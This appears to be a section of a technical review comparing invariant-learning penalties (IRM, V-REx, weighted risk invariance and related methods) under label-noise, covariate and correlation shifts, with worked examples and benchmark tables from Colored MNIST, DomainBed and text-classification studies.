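Suppose random flips change the labels of 10% of easy digits and 40% of hard ones. Easy digits make up 80% of the first environment and 20% of the second. A rule based on shape then has an error of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second. A rule based on colour has errors of 0.20 and 0.25, spread evenly over easy and hard digits. The weighted errors in the table count each example in proportion to how common its digit type is in the other environment.

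| Rule | Errors | Variance of errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.16, 0.34 | 0.0081 | 0.080, 0.080 |
| Colour | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.064, 0.080 |

If the risk is the error rate, V-REx selects the colour rule at every penalty weight, because that rule has lower total error and lower variance. Using the weighted errors reverses the comparison. The shape rule's weighted error in the first environment is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08. It is also 0.08 in the second environment, where the same two products appear in the opposite order.

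The same thing happens in regression. In the three-variable model, replace the noise in Y by noise that grows with the cause:

Y = X1 + X1·U

X2 = Y + N2

Here U and N2 are independent normal variables with variance 1. If the variance of X1 rises from 1 in one environment to 4 in the other, so does the risk of predicting Y by X1, while the risk of predicting Y by X2 stays at 1. No other linear predictor has the same risk in both environments, so a strong V-REx penalty selects X2 and discards the cause, X1. If the label noise had constant variance, the same shift in X1 would not change the causal predictor's risk.

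Rosenfeld and colleagues say that V-REx needs Var(Y|Φ(X)) to be invariant, in addition to the invariant mean that IRM needs. That is not enough in this example, because although Var(Y|X1) is the same function of X1 in both environments, its average differs when the distribution of X1 does.

Many causal methods exclude this kind of noise by assumption. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, note that the original ICP assumes noise independent of the causes, while some later methods assume only that it averages zero given the causes. The mixed-integer method of Zhang and colleagues also assumes independence. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) defines an invariant model as one with equal squared-error risks across environments, but X1's risks differ here. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026)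 treats risk as invariant only in a special linear model where environments add shifts to the variables.

The cause satisfies IRM's constraint in both examples, because the best coefficient on X1 alone is 1 in each environment and the probability of each label given the digit is the same across environments. In the digit example, though, the representation has to preserve which digits are hard. If it keeps only whether a digit is 5 or above, the probability of label 1 for those digits is 0.84 in the first environment and 0.66 in the second, which violates the constraint.

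### Weighted risk invariance

Wong and colleagues divide the inputs into causes C and spurious features S, and assume that every environment e has the form

Pₑ(C, S, Y) = Pₑ(C) · P(Y|C) · Pₑ(S|Y)

For two environments i and j, choose weights that depend only on the causes and satisfy α(c)·pᵢ(c) = β(c)·pⱼ(c), where p is the density of the causes. Any predictor f that uses only the causes then satisfies

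Eᵢ[α(C)·loss(f, Y)] = Eⱼ[β(C)·loss(f, Y)]

The proof takes two steps:

1. Neither the predictor nor the weights involve S, so S drops out of both averages. The left side becomes the integral of loss(f(c), y) · P(y|c) · α(c)pᵢ(c), and the right side has β(c)pⱼ(c) in place of the last factor.
2. P(y|c) is the same in both environments, and the choice of weights makes the last factors equal.

The weights can be a density ratio, as in ordinary importance weighting. Wong and colleagues prefer to weight each environment by the density of the causes in the other, so α = pⱼ and β = pᵢ. These weights don't require one environment to cover all the causes in the other, and they usually vary less. In the digit example, a ratio that matches the first environment to the second gives easy digits a weight of 0.25 and hard digits a weight of 4, which reduces the first environment's effective sample size to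 31% of its actual size. With density weights, the effective sample size is 64% in each environment.

The weights must not depend on the spurious features. If we weight the first environment to match the second on digits and colours together, the shape rule's error is 0.347 in the first and 0.340 in the second, even with unlimited data. Colour is an effect of the label, so matching colours changes how often a given digit has a flipped label.

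The training objective adds the squared differences between weighted risks to the ordinary risks:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Σ (Rᵢⱼ(f) − Rⱼᵢ(f))², summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j

Rᵢⱼ is the risk in environment i weighted by the density from environment j. With constant weights, the penalty equals the V-REx penalty up to a constant factor. In the digit example, shape has a lower objective than colour once λ exceeds about 98.

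### When equal weighted risks exclude shortcuts

A predictor that uses spurious features can also have the same weighted risk in every environment. In the regression example, only the distribution of X1 changes, so weighting makes the two environments identical and every predictor has equal risk in both. The method then gives the ERM solution, 0.286·X1 + 0.714·X2. The penalty excludes X2 only if the equation for X2 also changes, for instance if the variance of N2 rises.

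Theorem 1 of Wong and colleagues gives conditions under which equal weighted risks are enough to exclude spurious features. It assumes that Y is a linear function of the causes plus normal noise, and that each spurious feature is a multiple of Y plus normal noise, where both the multiple and the noise vary by environment. If there are more environments than spurious features and the weighted environments are in general position, any linear model whose weighted squared-error risks are equal across environments gives every spurious feature a coefficient of zero. Minimizing the ordinary risk then determines the coefficients on the causes.

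General position rules out weights that are zero everywhere, which would let any model pass. It also rules out environments whose differences cancel. With one spurious feature, the difference between two weighted risks is a quadratic function of that feature's coefficient. This difference is zero when the coefficient is zero and usually at one other value, so a third environment is needed to exclude that other value. The formal definition therefore requires more than twice as many pairs of environments as spurious features. Wong and colleagues prove that general position holds with probability 1 for density-ratio weights. They only conjecture this for other weights, including the density weights they use.

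The theorem also assumes the label noise has the same variance for every input, so it doesn't formally cover the case that motivated the method. The cancellation in its proof relies on a fixed P(Y|C) and a linear mean, which suggests the result extends to noise that varies with the causes.

### Learning the weights

Someone who knew the causes could compute the weights, but would no longer need the penalty to find the causes. Wong and colleagues therefore learn both together. A network produces a representation Φ(X) and a prediction, and a separate model for each environment estimates the density of Φ(X). Training alternates between two steps:

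1. Hold the density models fixed and train the predictor on the ordinary risk plus the weighted penalty.
2. Hold the predictor fixed and update the density models.

The density models could remove the penalty by returning zero everywhere, so the loss also includes the average of −log d(Φ(X)), where d is the estimated density, to discourage low values. The researchers also restrict the estimates to a fixed range. If a density model returned the same value for every input, the penalty would become the V-REx penalty, so poor estimates can bring back the original problem.

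Wong and colleagues give no guarantee that this procedure converges. In a regression with one cause and one spurious feature, they weighted by the exact joint density of both inputs. The coefficient on the spurious feature still went to zero, even when the model started training by relying only on that feature. This test was much easier than learning from images because the inputs were normally distributed and already separate.

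### Two versions of Colored MNIST

To test the method on images, Wong and colleagues changed the label noise in Colored MNIST. They flipped the labels of the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 with probability 5% and those of the other digits with probability 25%. In one version, every environment has the same mixture of digits. In the other, the first training environment has 65% of the low-noise digits, the second has 5% and the test environment has 30%, with other digits added to make the environments equal in size.

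The low-noise digits make up about 40% of MNIST, so they account for roughly 78% and 6% of the two shifted training environments and 36% of the shifted test environment. A perfect shape rule would have error rates of about 9% and 24% in training and 18% at test.

The researchers first computed the penalties on simplified data with two inputs, digit and colour. When the mixture was the same in every environment, the V-REx penalty was zero for the digit rule and 0.0054 for the colour rule. When the mixture shifted, the penalty was 0.0011 for the digit rule and 0.0004 for the colour rule, so V-REx penalised the colour rule less. The weighted penalty for the digit rule was zero in both cases, while for the colour rule it was 0.0047 without the shift and 0.0008 with it.

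They then trained networks on the images. The table gives the average test accuracy over five random seeds, with standard errors.

| Method | Same mixture of digits | Shifted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% ± 2.3 | 51.1% ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 67.2% ± 2.7 | 61.3% ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4% ± 2.3 | 58.2% ± 2.3 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% ± 2.9 | 74.7% ± 3.8 |

V-REx lost 9.2 points, almost three standard errors of the difference. The best accuracy achievable from shape fell only from about 83% to 82%, so a harder test set doesn't explain the loss. IRM lost 5.9 points, only about one standard error, so five seeds don't establish that the shift harmed it.

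The weighted method also beat V-REx by nearly eight points without the shift, where the V-REx penalty on the digit rule is zero, so some of its advantage must come from something other than correcting unequal risks, such as easier optimization. The researchers chose every method's settings using validation data from the test environment.

They also tested whether the learned densities respond to shape, using them to tell ordinary digits from mirrored ones on the original Colored MNIST. The densities scored 0.595 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the networks' confidence instead gave 0.565 for IRM and 0.525 for V-REx. The densities' score has a standard error of 0.039, so it is weak evidence that they describe the digits well.

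### Why IRM can need more data

With unlimited data, the right predictor satisfies IRM's constraint here, because the constraint does not depend on how common each value of the representation is. Wong and colleagues argue that IRM's difficulty is the amount of data. IRMv1 averages the gradient over a whole environment, so a violation confined to a few examples has little effect on the average.

Suppose a predictor for the first training set of the original Colored MNIST uses colour on a tenth of the images, with confidence 0.85, and shape on the rest, with confidence 0.75. The gradient averages 0.087 on the images where it uses colour and zero on the others, so the overall average is 0.0087. Distinguishing this from zero by two standard errors takes about 13,000 images. If we knew on which images the predictor used colour, about 2,600 would be enough, because about 260 of them would be images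 of that kind. If the predictor used colour on only 1% of images, we would need about 1.2 million images without that knowledge and 26,000 with it.

A shift in the causes can create this situation by leaving few examples in the range that both environments cover. The weighted penalty is also an average, but it gives more weight to that range. In a simulation with a large shift, Wong and colleagues found that IRM kept selecting a spurious classifier as the sample grew, while the weighted method quickly approached the invariant one.

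*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* also warns that a small average gradient can hide uneven behaviour. Its method gives difficult examples more weight within each environment, both in the ordinary risk and in a gradient penalty like IRM's. In three synthetic settings, weighting both raised accuracy on the worst group by 3.2 to 7.9 points compared with weighting only the ordinary risk. The weights are meant to expose difficult examples, not to give the environments the same mixture of causes. Because examples can be difficult only because their labels are noisy, the method limits how much weight a few examples can receive.

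### Synthetic environments from one dataset

Weighting can also create environments where none were recorded. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) weights the examples of a single dataset according to the prediction g(X). One environment might contain only the cases with a prediction below 3, and another only those below 5. Because the weights depend only on X, P(Y|X) stays the same across environments.

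A predictor has the same risk in all these environments exactly when its mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. With R = (Y − g(X))², the penalty is

T(g) = average over s of ( E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[R] · P(g(X) ≤ s) )²

Here 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the thresholds s follow the distribution of the predictions. The method minimizes E[R] + λT(g). It assumes that Y = g₀(X) + ε, where g₀ is the causal predictor and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X), so the penalty T(g₀) is zero.

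This assumption excludes the regression example above. At a predicted value t, the causal predictor X1 has a mean squared error of t², so its penalty is 0.031 when X1 has variance 1. The assumption also excludes the digit example, where the label is 0 or 1. If the predicted probability p is correct, the mean squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for easy digits and 0.24 for hard ones. Yang and colleagues prove that when the assumption fails, a growing penalty leads to the lowest-risk predictor among those whose error is the same at every predicted value. That predictor is not necessarily the causal one.

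The assumption can hold even when the noise depends on inputs that are unrelated to the prediction. For example, it holds if draughts affect the noise but are independent of the heater setting, and only the setting affects the average temperature.

When several real environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty separately in each, so the noise level can differ between environments. This assumption is almost the opposite of the one behind weighted risk invariance. The table shows which methods accept a true cause of a numerical label, given unlimited data and a correct model for the label's mean.

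| Method | Noise level changes by environment | Noise varies with the cause, and the cause shifts |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | no | no |
| IRM | yes | yes |
| ICP, fast test | no | no |
| Nonlinear ICP | no | yes |
| Weighted risk invariance | no | yes |
| Penalty of Yang and colleagues in each environment | yes | no |

The causal predictor can have zero penalty and still not be selected. With a single dataset, Yang and colleagues also have to assume that no predictor with zero penalty is correlated with the label noise. This assumption fails if all the variables are jointly normal, because the ordinary least-squares predictor then has zero penalty and the lowest risk. In the original three-variable model with all variances equal to 1, the method would therefore choose ½·X1 + ½·X2 at every penalty weight, just as ERM does.

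Their simulations use non-normal noise that is independent of the cause. In a linear simulation, ERM's mean squared error rose from 2.86 in training to between 8.93 and 13.86 when the equation for an effect of Y changed. The new method's error stayed close to the causal predictor's 4.01 throughout. In a nonlinear simulation, the new method reduced the highest error across three shifts from 5.01 to 2.30, compared with about 1 for the causal predictor. These results support the method where its assumption holds, but the simulations don't test it on noise that varies with the cause.

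In gene-expression data, the method used only cells without an intervention and reduced the highest error across 50 new environments from 1.113 to 0.741. The researchers chose the penalty weight by its test error, and the best value was always the largest they tried. They do not yet have a rule for choosing the weight from training data.

### Invariant quantiles

Noise that varies with the input can also reveal causes that methods based on the mean would miss. Fu and Jiang look for relationships that stay the same across environments at a chosen quantile of Y. If Y = X1 + D·U, where D measures how draughty a room is and U is standard normal, D has no effect on the mean of Y. But the 84th percentile of Y is about X1 + D, so D has a coefficient of about 1 there, even when D shifts between environments. Their method requires the chosen quantile to be a linear function of Y's causes with the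 same coefficients in every environment, while the rest of the noise distribution may vary.

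## Whether measured results follow the kind of shift (2020–2026)

The derivations so far predict which penalty will do better under a given kind of shift. Experiments support some of these predictions, mostly on data that researchers built to contain that shift.

### Colored MNIST with added covariate shift

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the three versions of Colored MNIST mentioned earlier to test the prediction that V-REx outperforms IRM when covariate shift accompanies a changing shortcut. A number p controls the imbalance in each version. At p = 0 the two training sets have no inputs in common, which implies a share of p in one set and 1 − p in the other. At p = 0.5 there is no imbalance.

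| Version | Meaning of p | What else shifts | Settings that beat chance: V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | share of digits 0 to 4 | shape and label frequencies | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | share of 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 removed | shape only | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | share of the first of two shades of each colour | shade only | 2.0% | 0% |

The last two columns come from the search over 340 settings, with p = 0.1 in the first two versions and 0.2 in the third. Beating chance means a test accuracy above 50%, which is a low threshold given that the shape rule reaches 75%.

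The ranking agrees with the prediction, but the reason is less clear. Neither penalty rules out the shape rule in any version. The problem is the imbalance, which helps the model tell which environment an image comes from.

In the colour version with p = 0.2, suppose the first shade makes up 80% of the set where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and 20% of the set where it matches 90% of the time. A rule that predicts the label from colour, with confidence 0.73 for the first shade and 0.92 for the second, has an IRMv1 gradient of zero in both sets. Its cross-entropy risks add up to 0.87, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective at every penalty weight. Its test accuracy would be 10%. Full IRM would exclude this rule, because an image of a given shade has a different label probability in each set.

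V-REx has a similar loophole. A colour rule with confidences of 0.80 and 0.59 has a risk of 0.52 in both sets, below the shape rule's 0.56. In the digit version, the group a digit belongs to can serve as the same clue. This helps explain why both methods failed under most settings, but not why V-REx failed less often.

### Benchmarks sorted by shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured two kinds of shift between training and test data. Let z be a feature that does not cause the label, with density p in training and q at test. Then

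diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. Training on photographs and testing on sketches gives a diversity shift, while a reversed relationship between colour and label gives a correlation shift. The definitions assume equal label frequencies. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026) still uses this division and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

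To estimate diversity shift and correlation shift, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, then estimate the densities of the features it has learned. If colour matches the label with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test, and is the only feature whose relationship to the label changes, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.8, while their estimate was 0.67. When they instead turned the test digits blue, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift.

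They then compared 16 methods, including ERM, on seven datasets. The table gives test accuracy for three of the methods. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles in varied contexts.

| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | diversity | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Office-Home | diversity | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
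| Terra Incognita | diversity | 42.6% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Camelyon17 | diversity | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Colored MNIST | correlation | 29.9% | 60.2% | 56.3% |
| CelebA (modified) | correlation | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| NICO | correlation | 72.1% | 73.3% | 71.5% |

No method beat ERM on both groups. Ye and colleagues give a method one point for each dataset where it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtract one where it trails by more than that. IRM gets −1 on the diversity group and 0 on the correlation group, and V-REx gets −1 and +1. These scores are fragile. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so IRM loses a point there for scoring 0.4 percentage points lower. V-REx's +1 comes entirely from Colored MNIST.

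The first four rows fit the theory, since a penalty on label relationships that change has little to correct when the test images are simply new. CelebA and NICO fit less well, because their main shift is the kind that IRM and V-REx target, yet neither method clearly improves on ERM. One possible reason is that the measure compares training data with test data, whereas a penalty can help only if the shortcut varies among the training environments.

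Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, built their shifts from labelled attributes such as shape and colour. They distinguish three kinds:

- Spurious correlation: two attributes are correlated in training but independent at test.
- Low-data drift: some values of an attribute are rare in training but not at test.
- Unseen data shift: some values never occur in training.

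"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" reports results from more than 85,000 models, trained using 19 methods on six image datasets. IRM was one of five domain generalization methods tested, and V-REx was not included. These five methods gave limited gains, most noticeably under low-data drift and unseen data shift, where DANN did best. CycleGAN, which generates copies of images with one attribute changed, was the most reliable method under spurious correlation. Pretraining on a large image collection helped most under low-data drift.

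Invariance methods therefore helped least under the shift they seem best suited to. The conflict between matching and label frequencies may explain part of this. Wiles and colleagues say these methods aim for a representation independent of the nuisance attribute. If that attribute is colour and most hearts in training are red, no representation that preserves shape can be independent of it. Results also depended on which attribute the methods had to predict. On one dataset, every method generalized perfectly to unseen shapes when predicting colour, but not to unseen colours when predicting shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone.

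### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a software suite that gives every method the same network, search budget and rule for choosing settings. The paper found that carefully tuned ERM did better on average than eight alternatives. The next table averages the results of two later studies over five image collections, and again without DomainNet, a large collection in six styles.

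| Study and rule for choosing settings | Collections | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Weighted risk invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastwood and colleagues, training environments | five | 63.3% | 61.6% | 61.9% | – |
| | without DomainNet | 68.9% | 68.5% | 69.0% | – |
| Wong and colleagues, test environment | five | 62.0% | 60.1% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| | without DomainNet | 69.2% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 69.9% |

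IRM and V-REx fall behind ERM almost entirely because of DomainNet. On the other four datasets, all methods are within a percentage point of one another. The weighted method led V-REx by 16.5 points on the Colored MNIST version with uneven noise and shifting digits, but it leads by 0.3 points on these four.

Some newer tables repeat older results rather than add new evidence. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM on PACS, but takes both figures from the 2021 DomainBed results.

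### Why the methods tie

The rule for choosing settings can hide a real difference between methods. In DomainBed's results for Colored MNIST, which *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces, ERM scores 51.5%, IRM 52.0% and V-REx 51.8%. Each score is an average over three environments, each used in turn as the test set. When the environment with reversed colours is in the training data, colour is nearly useless on average, so a model learns shape and scores about 75%. When that environment is the test set, a model that relies on colour scores 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53%, close to all three scores, so all three methods probably relied on colour when tested on the reversed environment. Validation on the training environments encourages this, because colour predicts the label better than shape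 there.

Ye and colleagues used test data to choose their Colored MNIST settings, and IRM beat ERM by 30 points. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports 52.0% for ERM alone under one selection rule and 34.2% under another.

Selection can't be the main explanation for the results on natural images, because Wong and colleagues also chose settings on the test environment and the methods still tied. But they trained every method on fixed features from a network already trained with ERM, which limited how much any penalty could change.

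Accuracy can also depend much more on the starting weights than on the choice between IRM and V-REx. On the usual Colored MNIST split, Eastwood and colleagues got 52.5% with IRM and 55.2% with V-REx from random initial weights. When they began with a period of ordinary training, the same penalties reached 69.7% and 71.6%.

By the measure of Ye and colleagues, three of the five collections (PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita) mainly have diversity shift, which is the wrong kind for invariance penalties. That would account for ties on those three, though CelebA and NICO show that the right kind of shift doesn't guarantee a gain.

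Wong and colleagues suggest that V-REx does well on some real datasets because label noise there is about equal across environments. These comparisons can't test that explanation because none of the studies measured label noise by environment. Equal noise would prevent a known failure of V-REx, but V-REx would still beat ERM only if there were also a shortcut to remove.

Eastwood and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides how performance varies between test environments. On iWildCam, which contains animal photographs from 48 test cameras, IRM had a higher mean risk than ERM (1.53 against 1.31) and a higher risk on the worst camera (7.46 against 5.25), but a lower risk at the 90th percentile of cameras (2.36 against 2.73). DomainBed's datasets have four or six environments each, too few for such a comparison.

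### Text shortcuts and mixed shifts in 2026

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent support for IRM. It tested whether the origin of a shortcut matters for text classifiers. The researchers inserted marker words into texts, or selected texts, so that the shortcut came from the label, from a hidden common cause or from selection. In the label and selection cases, the shortcut matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test. In the hidden-cause case, the marker did not match the cause in 1% of texts in one training environment, 10% in the other and all texts at test. Both methods trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed.

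The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Helpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower because it did not use a shortcut that helps there. Predicting film genre is an anticausal task, but the researchers kept the classes balanced in every environment, which removes the conflict that label shift creates. The study confirms that IRM works under these conditions, as expected, but it did not test V-REx or the unequal class frequencies under which IRM should fail.

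They also used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the match at test time. Across ten pairs of professions, accuracy averaged 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text gives fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, though, IRM reached only 47.1%, below chance.

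In a third test, they added one actor's name to positive film reviews and another's to negative ones. ERM scored 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. A strong IRM penalty narrowed the gap, with scores of 72.6% and 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A penalty a tenth as strong gave the best overall test accuracy, 74.5%, barely above ERM's 73.9%.

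How researchers define the environments may matter more than which dataset they use. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues found little benefit from IRM on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, when the environments were genres of text, but IRM did better when the environments differed in how common a known bias was. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* reports that, in the same study, IRM's performance depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the shortcut was.

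Real data often combine several shifts. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, from January 2026, simulates this with two features. The stable feature matches the label 80% of the time throughout. In the hardest setting, the spurious feature matches it 99.9% and 90% of the time in training, but 20% and 0.1% of the time at test. The variance of the feature noise also rises, from 0.1 and 0.2 in training to 2.0 and 2.5 at test.

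The paper's method, ECTR, gives difficult examples more weight within each environment. It beat V-REx in all five paired runs of this setting, by an average of 2.3 points. But its accuracy in the worst environment was 42.3% with a standard deviation of 22 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the random draw. Because the correlation and the noise change together, the comparison doesn't show how much harm each one does.

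On CelebA, the paper reports the following accuracies:

| Method | Average | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| RDM | 69.8% | 57.9% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 70.1% | 58.4% |
| ECTR | 77.6% | 73.9% |

V-REx and the weighted method again perform nearly equally. The weighted method used fixed features here, so the comparison isn't purely between penalties. On house prices, ECTR had a mean squared error of 0.415, compared with 0.557 for V-REx and 0.643 for RDM.

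### What to check before choosing a penalty

**Label frequencies** are the easiest to check. With two balanced classes and 1,000 examples per environment, the difference between two observed frequencies has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Wang and Veitch found that whether to balance the labels depends on the causal direction. Label counts don't show that direction. For example, balancing would break the stable relationship between digit and label in the class-imbalance version of Colored MNIST. Equal frequencies in training also give no information about the next environment.

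**Residual variance** in each environment matters most for V-REx, which needs the causes to predict the label equally well in all of them. Fitting one model to the pooled data and comparing its errors across environments can give the wrong answer, because the result depends on which features the model uses. In the original Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour has different error rates in the training sets, which can be mistaken for unequal noise even though a rule based on shape has the same error rate in each. In the three-variable model, when only the label noise changes, a model that predicts Y from its effect X2 has equal errors across environments, so the comparison misses the change.

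Repeated labelling avoids this problem. With two classes, if two people independently mislabel 10% of cases in one environment and 25% in another, they will disagree on 18% of cases in the first and 37.5% in the second. But mistakes that both people make for the same reason remain hidden.

**Input overlap** can be measured with a classifier that guesses the environment from the input. For two environments of equal size, its best possible accuracy is ½ ∫ max(p(x), q(x)) dx, by a theorem of Ye and colleagues, where p and q are the two input densities. This is 50% when the input distributions are identical and 100% when they share no inputs. A high score may reflect something irrelevant, such as a camera's watermark, while the features that matter overlap well. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut whose link to the label changes between environments. Colour is such a shortcut in Colored MNIST,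 but the best accuracy from shape and colour is only 52.5%. Giving the classifier the label as well raises this to 55%. Any such increase means that P(Y|X) differs between the environments, but it doesn't show which feature is responsible.

**Fit within each environment** can reveal a misspecified model. If a more flexible model has clearly lower error on held-out data from the same environment, the simpler model's best fits may differ between environments because of its functional form, not because the relationship changes. The test data must be held out because a large network can memorize its training examples. Even then, a curve can look straight over a narrow range of inputs. A good fit also doesn't ensure that a penalty will work. A network can learn the shape rule in Colored MNIST, but IRM and V-REx failed under most settings when Krueger and colleagues added covariate shift.
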